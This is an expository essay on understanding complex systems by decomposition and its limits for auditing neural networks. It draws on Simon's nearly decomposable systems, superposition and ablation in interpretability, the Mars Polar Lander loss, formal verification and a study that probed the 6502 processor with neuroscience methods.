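# Understanding Complex Systems by Decomposition, and Its Limits for Auditing Learned AI

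## What it means to understand a system by taking it apart

Decomposition is a method for understanding a complex system by dividing it into parts, studying each part, and combining the results to explain or predict what the whole does. Mechanics use it on engines and biologists use it on cells. Researchers have recently tried it on artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern language models and image classifiers. Developers design the process that trains a network, but they don't design its inner workings part by part. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers on which the network's behaviour depends. Auditing a network means finding out whether it has properties that matter for safety. Auditors would like to do this by examining how the network works inside, and how far they can depends on whether it can be divided into parts that can be studied separately, as an engine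 can.

A pendulum clock shows the method at its best. A falling weight drives a train of gears that ends in a toothed escape wheel. A rocking piece, the anchor, lets one tooth of that wheel pass for each full swing of the pendulum, there and back. A repairer can remove these parts and study them one at a time. A pendulum 99.4 centimetres long takes two seconds for a full swing, whether it hangs in the clock or from a nail. An escape wheel with 30 teeth therefore turns once a minute and can carry the seconds hand. Gears with a ratio of 60 to 1 connect it to the minute hand, and gears with a further ratio of 12 to 1 connect the minute hand to the hour hand. The repairer can also combine these facts to correctly predict the effects of changes nobody has yet made to this clock. Lengthening the pendulum by 1%, for example, makes each swing take about 0.5% longer, so the clock loses about seven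 minutes a day.

### Nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made the best-known argument that many other complex systems resemble the clock. He observed that complex systems tend to consist of subsystems, which have subsystems of their own, and that parts usually interact strongly within a subsystem and weakly between subsystems. He called a system nearly decomposable when these weak interactions are still too large to neglect.

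His example is a building with perfect outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between the rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. Simon gave no rates, but small numbers make the idea easy to check. Take two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Let the exchange rate be 10 per hour between cubicles in the same room, and 0.1 per hour between matching cubicles in different rooms (A1 with B1, A2 with B2). The temperature of A1 then changes, in degrees per hour, by

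10 × (A2 − A1) + 0.1 × (B1 − A1),

and the other three cubicles follow the same pattern. Inside a room the two cubicles approach each other from both sides, each at 10 times the gap, so the gap closes at 20 times its own size per hour. At that rate it falls to 37% of its starting value in a twentieth of an hour, or 3 minutes. The gap between the average temperatures of the two rooms closes at only 0.2 times its size per hour, and needs 5 hours to fall as far. With some arbitrary starting temperatures, the building behaves like this:

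| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | A1 if room A stood alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 26.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| 3 minutes | 23.4 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| 15 minutes | 21.8 | 21.8 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| 5 hours | 19.5 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 22.0 |
| 24 hours | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 |

Someone who ignored room B could predict A1's temperature to within about 0.2 degrees for the first 15 minutes, but would be off by 2.5 degrees after five hours. By then, the cubicles no longer matter separately, and one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Simon stated both points as general results. Over short times, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and over long times it depends on them only in an aggregate way. In this building, both depend on heat moving much faster within rooms than between them. If the rate between rooms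 were 5 instead of 0.1, the gap between rooms would fade in 6 minutes, leaving no useful period in which to study room A by itself.

Simon granted that this property is demanding and that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have it. He still thought such systems were common in nature, and explained why with a parable. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts and keep having to put their work down to answer the telephone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and joins those in tens, so an interruption destroys only the piece he is working on. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact count gives closer to 2,000, because Simon undercounted the time Hora spends on the pieces he finishes, but the argument still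 holds.) Complex systems that can form from stable intermediate pieces have time to evolve, and most others do not.

Simon also saw that the evidence might be biased. If some important complex systems are not hierarchic, he wrote, they may to a large extent "escape our observation and our understanding", because following all the interactions of their elementary parts would be beyond human memory and computation. People may understand the world because it is hierarchic, or it may look hierarchic because they fail to notice the parts that are not. Simon thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, but he did not pursue the question further.

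### Four conditions

According to Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, an analyst who decomposes a system assumes that studying the parts separately does not distort the results (*Engineering a Safer World*, 2011). This requires that each part act the same alone as it does in the whole, that there be no feedback loops or other nonlinear interactions, and that the rules for putting the parts back together be simple. In her lecture slides, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, she states the last requirement more concretely, as the ability to examine interactions two at a time. An alarm that sounds only when three switches are all closed violates this requirement, because testing any two switches with the third open will never set it off.

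On Leveson's account, these assumptions are reasonable for much of physics. A gas violates them, but it can still be studied statistically because its molecules are so numerous and interchangeable that averages describe them well. Organisms, societies and complex software have what systems theorists call organized complexity, which means they are too complex to analyze completely and too organized for averages to describe well. She argues that such systems need to be studied as wholes because some of their properties depend on how the parts fit together. Her example is a valve in a chemical plant. An engineer can measure the valve's reliability on a bench, but can only call it safe or unsafe in the context of a particular plant.

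If Leveson's assumptions had to hold exactly, they would rule out decomposing nearly any system, including Simon's building, whose rooms do interact. It is more useful to ask how large an error the analyst makes by treating the assumptions as true, and how long the approximation holds.

The ban on feedback also looks too strong. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers of science Bechtel and Richardson described how biologists search for mechanisms using two rules of thumb, which often work but sometimes mislead. Decomposition, in their narrower sense, separates a system's functions and its structures. Localization assigns particular functions to particular structures, as in saying that the pendulum keeps the time. Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997) traced how such explanations develop. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single area of the frontal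 cortex. In 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas. Later researchers often discover feedback between the areas, and then describe an integrated system whose parts have different jobs but constantly affect one another.

Bechtel defends using decomposition on systems with feedback, and his example is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. As the flywheel speeds up, weighted arms swing outward and begin to close the steam valve, which slows the flywheel again. Although this is a feedback loop, people explain it by describing what the flywheel, the arms and the valve each do. Bechtel makes the same point about the visual system of the macaque monkey, where researchers had mapped 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible, and still found that different regions handled colour, shape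 and movement. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, dispute that this holds for the brain in general, arguing that systems neuroscience contains explanations in which both localization and decomposition fail.

What Simon, Leveson, and Bechtel and Richardson have in common yields four conditions for judging whether someone has understood a system by decomposing it.

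1. Investigators can find distinct parts, and can state what each one does. The division need not be unique. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists explain the same animal through its organs, its cells or its molecules, depending on what they want to know, and see no reason to expect one true decomposition of a neural network.
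2. Each part behaves alone as it does in the whole. Given the same inputs, it responds in the same way on the bench and in place. Watt's valve passes this test, feedback or no feedback.
3. Recombining the parts predicts the whole, including in situations that the investigators did not use when they worked out the explanation. Where this fails and the whole does something that nobody foresaw from the parts, people speak of emergent behaviour.
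4. Little is left unexplained. Every decomposition neglects something, as the short-run account of room A neglects room B, and the investigators should be able to say how much.

A system can meet some of these and fail others. The fourth is the easiest to forget, because people can mistake a clear account of one part for an account of the whole system.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of small calculations. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight specific to that connection, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The number, or list of numbers,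 that some part of the network produces on a given input is its activation. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next.

The weights come from training. Developers start with random weights, run the network on examples, and score the results with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. The training program then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes all those changes, and repeats with new examples.

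Most language models are transformers. For each token of the text, a transformer keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its own output to it. A layer consists of attention heads, which bring in information from the lists of other tokens (only earlier ones in most language models), and a block of neurons, which works on one token's list at a time.

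This layout makes it hard to find parts like Simon's rooms, because all the heads and neurons add to the same list and any later head or neuron can use whatever is there. Simon met a similar problem in economics, where most industries deal mainly with a few others but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, and he had to loosen his definition to include it. His watchmaker argument does little to help here either, because it applies to things that form from stable pieces, whereas training adjusts all of a network's weights together and the usual loss does not reward a clear division of labour.

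Training can still produce a system whose parts do different jobs. Bechtel cites a 1991 experiment in which Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built a system from three small networks and a fourth that chose between them. The system learned to use one network to identify where a letter was and another to identify which letter it was. But the experimenters had separated the networks before training, which only determined what each one did.

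The obvious parts of an ordinary network are poor candidates for the first condition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to reverse engineer neural networks, reports that many single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Attention heads have the same problem. Whole layers seem too coarse, and some information appears to be spread across more than one layer.

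*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways of storing information in a network. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Suppose a distributed network learns that chimpanzees like onions. The patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas are similar, so training changes connections that both use, and the network becomes more likely to treat gorillas as liking onions too. That is often a sensible guess, but sharing connections between unrelated facts does harm, which is called interference. Distributed storage also makes a network harder to investigate, because "it is impossible to point to a particular place" where it keeps a given memory. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart still expected separate modules for quite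 different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module.

### Superposition

If information lies in patterns, the natural parts of a network may be patterns too. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers often find that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In a layer with two neurons, this space is a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

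The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Say they stand for French text, chess moves and legal citations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, note that for three equally important and equally rare features the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- chess: (−0.5, 0.87)
- law: (−0.5, −0.87)

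Multiplying the matching coordinates of two directions and adding the results gives their overlap. The overlap is −0.5 for every pair here, whereas it would be 0 for directions at right angles. A later layer can compute how strongly a feature is present by taking the overlap between the current activation and that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU.

When French is the only feature present, the activation is (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns the two negative ones into zero, so the output is exactly right. When the text is French and about chess, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and French and chess both read 0.5, half their true strength. When all three features are present, the directions cancel and all three read zero.

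The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if the features seldom occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then 99% of the inputs that contain any of them contain only one, and the reading is perfect. If each is present in half of inputs, that share drops to 43%. Rarity limits interference between features, much as thick walls limit heat flow between Simon's rooms. The ReLU is also necessary. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

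They also trained small networks to see whether this happens without anyone arranging it. One network had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles.

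The triangle also shows how a polysemantic neuron might arise. If the two coordinates are the outputs of two neurons, the first gives 1 for French and −0.5 for both chess and law, and the second gives 0.87 for chess and −0.87 for law. Someone who studied either neuron alone would see it respond to a mix of unrelated subjects, although the three features are distinct. If real networks work like this, they do have parts that meet the first condition, and the investigator only has to look for directions instead of neurons.

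The superposition hypothesis is far from established. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks. Sharkey and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful, and work on Qwen and Llama language models has since disputed it as the explanation of polysemantic neurons. Even where the hypothesis holds, finding the features is not enough to understand the network, because overlapping directions also create purposeless connections between features in the weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these connections a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model more broadly.

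### Ablation

Experimenters usually test a claim about a part by ablation, which means switching the part off or replacing it and seeing what changes in the whole system. In a neural network, they overwrite an activation during a run with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. They then compare the outputs or the loss with those of the unmodified network.

The triangle shows how such a test can mislead. Setting the first neuron to zero makes French text invisible to the network, but it also lowers the readings for chess and law from 1 to 0.75, so the neuron is not specific to French. Setting the second neuron to zero instead leaves the French reading intact but makes chess and law indistinguishable. Looking for directions instead of neurons does not entirely solve the problem, because the French direction lies along the first neuron's axis, and erasing that direction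 has exactly the same side effects as erasing the neuron.

Brain researchers have argued for decades over a similar inference from injuries, which act as unplanned ablations. If one patient loses ability X but keeps Y, and another loses Y but keeps X, this suggests that the brain handles X and Y in separate pathways. Bechtel reports that modellers have reproduced this pattern by damaging a single artificial network, so the pattern alone does not prove that there are two pathways. He adds that the damage produces this pattern because different regions of the network do different things. Damage can show that a part matters, but it is weaker evidence of what the part does.

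Rebuilding is a harder test, and at least one group has carried it out on part of a real network. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour, and this one involved about 50,000 weights and other trained numbers across five early layers. The researchers worked out what its neurons did. Some respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and still later ones combine those into curves. One of the researchers then used this description to set the weights of a fresh network by hand, without copying the trained values. The handmade detectors responded to the same images much as the trained ones did. This is good evidence on the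 third condition for curve detection, but that is an early step in the classifier's processing, and the result doesn't explain the rest of the network.

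## A lander lost with every part working as specified

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth to enter the atmosphere, as planned, and never made contact again. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built it for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme and appointed a board to investigate. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board concluded that the lander probably crashed because of how two parts interacted, although neither had broken. The lander ought to be an easy case for decomposition, because its engineers had divided it into parts themselves, specified what each should do, and tested many of them separately.

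### The descent

The lander was to come down on a parachute, separate from it, and brake with 12 small engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they might tip the lander over. Each of the three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and a signal from any one of them would stop the engines.

1. The legs swung out at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, some 4 minutes and 13 seconds after the lander entered the atmosphere. The jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal, which typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds in tests on the ground.
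2. The software was already reading each sensor every 10 milliseconds. When a sensor read "on" twice in a row, the software set a stored flag for that leg to "touchdown".
3. The jolt died away and the sensors went back to "off". The program had no instruction to reset the flag.
4. About 63 seconds later the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, and from then on the software could stop the engines. It first checked for broken sensors by looking for any that were on at that moment. All were off, so all passed.
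5. The software now had a flag that read "touchdown", from a sensor that had passed its check, at an altitude where it could act. It stopped the engines.
6. The lander was moving at about 13 metres per second. It fell the last 40 metres in a little over two seconds and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

Nobody can confirm this, because the lander sent no data during the descent. The project had decided to spend nothing on equipment that did not directly help the lander touch down. The board considered 33 possible failures and could not rule out seven, including a steep landing site and a loss of control, but it had little doubt that the early shutdown was the cause.

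Its best evidence came from a similar lander under construction for 2001. Engineers deployed that lander's three legs twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds can't cover two readings, and one of 20 or more always does. Between those lengths, the chance rises evenly, so a 12-millisecond signal has a one-in-five chance. So in each test, one leg was certain to set its flag, and one was enough. Harwood, reporting for CBS News, quoted an official as saying, "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us." Something else may have destroyed the lost lander first, but the flaw would almost certainly have destroyed a healthy one.

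### How the engineers missed it

The false signal was normal behaviour for these sensors, and some of the engineers knew about it. The requirements for the whole lander should have made it harmless, because they forbade any use of the sensor data until just above the surface. The written specification for the software left that rule out. It required 100 readings a second, a check for bad sensors, and a landing signal after two consecutive "on" readings from a good one. The program met this specification but violated the requirements for the whole lander.

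Another requirement was sensible but made matters worse. The software had to start reading the sensors well before it needed them, because sudden changes in the computer's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions. If the software had started reading them at 40 metres, the legs would already have settled.

The project came close to finding the problem several times. On 16 June 1997 a test of the legs showed the false signal. Two weeks later the software team reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensor. In June 1998 engineers deployed the legs with the landing software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the feet to check the sensors, but did not repeat the deployment. Another test simulated a sensor stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it. Nobody simulated a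 sensor that came on briefly and went off again until a test engineer working on the 2001 lander did so by accident. The engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines shut down.

JPL's board linked these misses to a shortage of people and money. The project had about half the budget of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier lander that was already cheap. Many key technical areas had only one engineer, much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week, and communication between groups broke down.

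The lander met the four conditions better than its crash suggests. Its engineers knew its parts, and the sensor and the software each behaved on the bench much as they would have in flight. The project failed on the third condition, because the engineers predicted a safe landing by combining incomplete descriptions of the parts. The software team did not know about the false signal, and the leg team may not have known that the software stored its readings. The crash follows from these two facts in a few steps of logic, so the lander could be decomposed, but its engineers did it badly.

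### Failure analysis

Two standard methods of safety analysis work through a system part by part. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list every part, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the whole. In a fault tree, they work in the opposite direction, tracing an unwanted event back through its possible causes until they reach events whose probabilities they can estimate. They join causes with an OR if any one of them is enough, and with an AND if all of them must occur together.

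This small fault tree for the event "the engines stop too early" uses invented probabilities per landing and assumes that the basic events are independent.

| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three sensors sticks on | 1 − 0.999³ | 0.003 |
| The sensor check misses it | estimate | 0.01 |
| A stuck sensor stops the engines | 0.003 × 0.01 (AND) | 0.00003 |
| The computer fails and sends a false shutdown command | estimate | 0.0005 |
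| A fuel valve fails and closes | estimate | 0.002 |
| **The engines stop too early** | about the sum of the last three (OR) | **0.0025** |

The fault tree gives a probability of failure of about 1 in 400. Better valves could reduce it, and perfect parts would make it zero. But even with perfect parts, the actual lander would have stopped its engines at 40 metres nearly every time. The tree doesn't account for this because each of its basic events is the failure of a part, and no part failed.

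The assumption of independence is also a problem, because a single jolt shook all three sensors. Spare parts can even increase this kind of risk. If the jolt gives each leg's sensor an even chance of setting its flag, a lander that relied on one sensor would crash half the time. With three sensors, any of which can stop the engines, it would crash 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of the time.

Fault trees can represent such accidents, since an analyst can always add "the software stores a false signal from the legs" as another cause. A team at JPL came close to doing so. After NASA lost a sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, more than 50 senior engineers drew up a fault tree for the lander's descent that included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin then described how it had designed and tested the software, and the engineers were left with no concerns because the information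 they received was wrong.

Before launch, the project analysed failure modes for the lander as a system but drew fault trees only for certain mechanisms. The board wanted future projects to draw a fault tree for the whole spacecraft early on and to update it as the design changed.

### Perrow and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people analyze them. He began developing his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the theory as resting on two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly changes others. In a system with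 both properties, separate small failures combine, and their effects spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents system accidents, or normal accidents, because he thought such systems were bound to have them.

Perrow thought that backup devices do not solve the problem, because they add complexity of their own. In 1966, for example, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be extremely serious.

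Much of this fits the lander. The swing of a leg affected the engines in a way nobody had planned, and once the engines stopped, there were two seconds left before impact and no operator to intervene. But Perrow was mainly concerned with combinations of failures, and no part of the lander failed. Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can also happen when working components interact unsafely.

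They accept Perrow's two properties and his criticism of backups, but find his conclusion too pessimistic, because he considers no remedy except backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove complexity that serves no purpose, or loosen the coupling between parts. And engineers don't have to foresee every accident, because some protections, such as lifeboats, are useful whatever makes the ship sink.

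Dulac and colleagues use air traffic control as an example of loose coupling. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited how controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. Other researchers had cited its safety record against Perrow, as proof that people can run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that air traffic control is safe because its designers removed the tight coupling, much like putting thick insulation between the rooms in Simon's example.

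Leveson's approach in *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as a property of the whole system, as with the valve that is safe only in a particular plant. Engineers start with constraints that the whole system must satisfy, such as "the engines must not stop before the lander is on the ground". They then look for any interaction that could violate a constraint, including a working part giving a command at the wrong time. This is a better starting point than asking what happens if a sensor breaks, but it is also easy to recommend after the fact. The 50 engineers at JPL did consider a false touchdown signal, and with Leveson's method they would still have needed an accurate account of what the software did with it.

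### Fixing the interfaces

Engineers can choose a system's interfaces, the points where its parts affect each other, and keep them narrow enough for separate study of the parts to be valid. The repair to the 2001 lander did this with one line of code, which reset the flag to "no touchdown" before each new comparison of readings. After that, a jolt at 1,500 metres could no longer affect the engines at 40 metres, and a programmer could study the shutdown logic without knowing how the legs unfold.

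Computer scientists call the general method assume-guarantee reasoning. If component M1 guarantees A, and component M2 guarantees P whenever A holds, then the two together guarantee P. The only thing someone studying M2 needs to know about M1 is that it guarantees A.

On the lander, M1 is the legs with their sensors, M2 is the software, and P is "the engines stop only after touchdown". Leaving aside broken sensors, which the software checks for separately, the original program needs this assumption:

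- A: a sensor reads "on" twice in a row only when its foot is on the ground.

The original program does guarantee P whenever A holds. But the legs do not guarantee A, as the test of June 1997 had shown, so the argument fails at its first step. With the extra line of code, a weaker assumption is enough:

- A′: below 40 metres, a sensor reads "on" twice in a row only when its foot is on the ground.

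The legs settle about a minute before the lander reaches 40 metres, so M1 guarantees A′, and P follows. Using the rule would have required someone to write A down and ask the leg team whether it was true, although the rule alone would not have revealed the jolt to the engineers.

Feedback complicates the rule, because each component's guarantee may then depend on the other's. Suppose that M1 outputs 0 whenever M2 does, and M2 outputs 0 whenever M1 does. Both could still output 1 forever. But if both start at 0, and each outputs 0 whenever the other's previous output was 0, then both stay at 0, because neither can be the first to change. Feedback therefore doesn't rule out this kind of decomposition, which supports Bechtel's defence of it for Watt's governor.

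### Machine-checked proofs

In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of a program and prove that the code satisfies it, and another program checks every step of the proof. Until recently, this took a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, the first general-purpose operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor) to have such a proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

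Language models have made such proofs take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem, in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs build on fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs show 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes, whereas running a fuzz test checks only the inputs it generates.

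They do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never call, or show that the library's answers are right. A library that unpacked a compressed file into the wrong text without crashing could pass. They also apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux, so they hold for a real computer only as far as it matches the model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a type of processor that is harder to model but far more widely used. Leip and his colleagues worked on the compiled program, so they did not have to trust the compiler.

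Choosing the specification is still difficult. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing the right specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying so, but the loss of the lander supports their argument. A proof that its software met the written software specification could well have succeeded, because the specification omitted the sentence that mattered.

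Developers of a neural network have no comparable specification. The weights are as exact as any program, and researchers have proved some facts about small networks. But to use assume-guarantee reasoning on a language model, developers would first need a P, a precise statement of what the model must or must not do. The training loss only measures how well the model predicts text, and nobody has a formal definition of honest or harmless behaviour. Developers would also need an assumption, A, for each place where they divided the network. The lander's investigators could find the missing sentence by comparing two documents, but no document states what one layer of a transformer may assume about another, even though all the layers share the residual stream. Investigators have to infer such assumptions from the trained network and then show that they hold for untested inputs.

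## Two chips open to full inspection, one designed and one evolved

The Mars Polar Lander sent nothing back during its descent, so its investigators had to work from documents and a sister craft. People who study a neural network, by contrast, can read every weight and record every activation. Two experiments on computer chips show how much such access helps in dividing a system into parts. In one, two neuroscientists applied their field's methods to a processor that engineers already understood. In the other, a researcher had a computer search for a circuit that did one simple job, then tried to find out how the circuit worked.

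### A processor studied like a brain

The MOS 6502 processor came out in 1975. It, or a nearly identical version, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. The Visual6502 project dissolved the casings of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. Each transistor is a switch that the voltage on one wire opens or closes. The chip has another 1,018 transistors, which only hold wires at a default voltage. The project's simulator calculates the state of every transistor and wire accurately enough to run old video games.

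Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the simulated chip as if it were a laboratory animal, with three games as its behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They ran each game for ten simulated seconds with nobody playing. The simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes of noise-free data per second, with nothing hidden.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch on the parts it needs. The signals might make the arithmetic unit add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores of eight bits each. The arithmetic unit contains adders, an adder consists of logic gates, and a gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted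 to know whether someone using the standard tools of neuroscience would discover this hierarchy.

They began with the wiring, using an algorithm to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by their connections. One type stored bits, two consisted mostly of inverters (gates that turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1), and another controlled how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. These types are real, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the types don't explain anything about instructions or how the chip carries them out.

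Neuroscientists often look for cells whose firing rate follows some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor's switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared each transistor's spiking rate with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors followed brightness closely, but the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording suspect the correlation arises because both the chip's work and the brightness change between stages of a game.

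Next they compared 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. A single gate can produce this pattern. Suppose wires A and B are on or off at random, and C is on when exactly one of them is on. The state of any one wire doesn't help predict the state of either of the others, but any two states determine the third. If all three were independent, they would all be on an eighth of the time, but they never are. Adders use this gate, so an engineer would expect such statistics from a processor. The gate also fails Leveson's requirement, since nobody can understand it by examining its wires two at a time.

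Averaging activity over patches of the chip, much as an electrode or a brain scanner does, gave rhythms like those of real brains, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation. A test called Granger causality, applied to the same averages, checks whether one region's past helps predict another region's future better than that other region's past alone does. The test correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic go. For Pitfall it found no influence in the other direction, although the accumulator obviously affects the registers.

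The last method, dimensionality reduction, was the only one to use all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximated their activity as weighted sums of six signals that vary over time. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method therefore found signals that matter to the chip, but they reveal little about what it computes. Jonas and Kording chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They recognized the signals by comparing them with a list of 25 known ones, which someone studying an unknown chip would not have.

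### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording also damaged the chip. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that no longer started | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one too many, so one of them must be slightly off.)

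None of the 186 transistors can have been designed for Donkey Kong, because the chip is six years older than the game. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", but researchers who got a similar result from a brain would be tempted to conclude that some of its parts were specific to the game.

An invented example shows how the illusion arises. In binary addition, two 1s in the same column give 0 and carry a 1 to the next column. Suppose one transistor pulls the lowest column's carry wire down to 0 when there is nothing to carry. If an experimenter forces the transistor on, the wire stays at 0. A game that adds 3 and 4 (011 + 100) still gets 7, because no column needs to carry. A game that adds 3 and 1 (011 + 001) gets 2 instead of 4, and may crash. The experimenter would then label the transistor as specific to the second game, although it helps with any sum in any program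 and the next game tested might need it too.

The 1,565 harmless lesions are just as hard to interpret. The test stopped at the first frame, so it would have missed a transistor that matters only for an instruction the game uses later.

*On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) points out that this kind of work assumes structural and functional parts match one to one. In the 6502 they match fairly well at the level of modules, where one area of silicon adds and another decodes, but transistors do not match up with games in this way. Researchers who ablate parts of a language model can make the same mistake if they name a part after the task that failed without it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that neuroscientists have repeatedly faced the problem of knowing what they can infer from each kind of observation, and that people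 who study artificial networks now face it too.

### Objections to the 6502 study

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some listeners said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports both reactions and objections from the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. He called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" because brains have spare circuits that take over when others fail, their connections change as they learn, and, unlike computers, they do not separate software from hardware.

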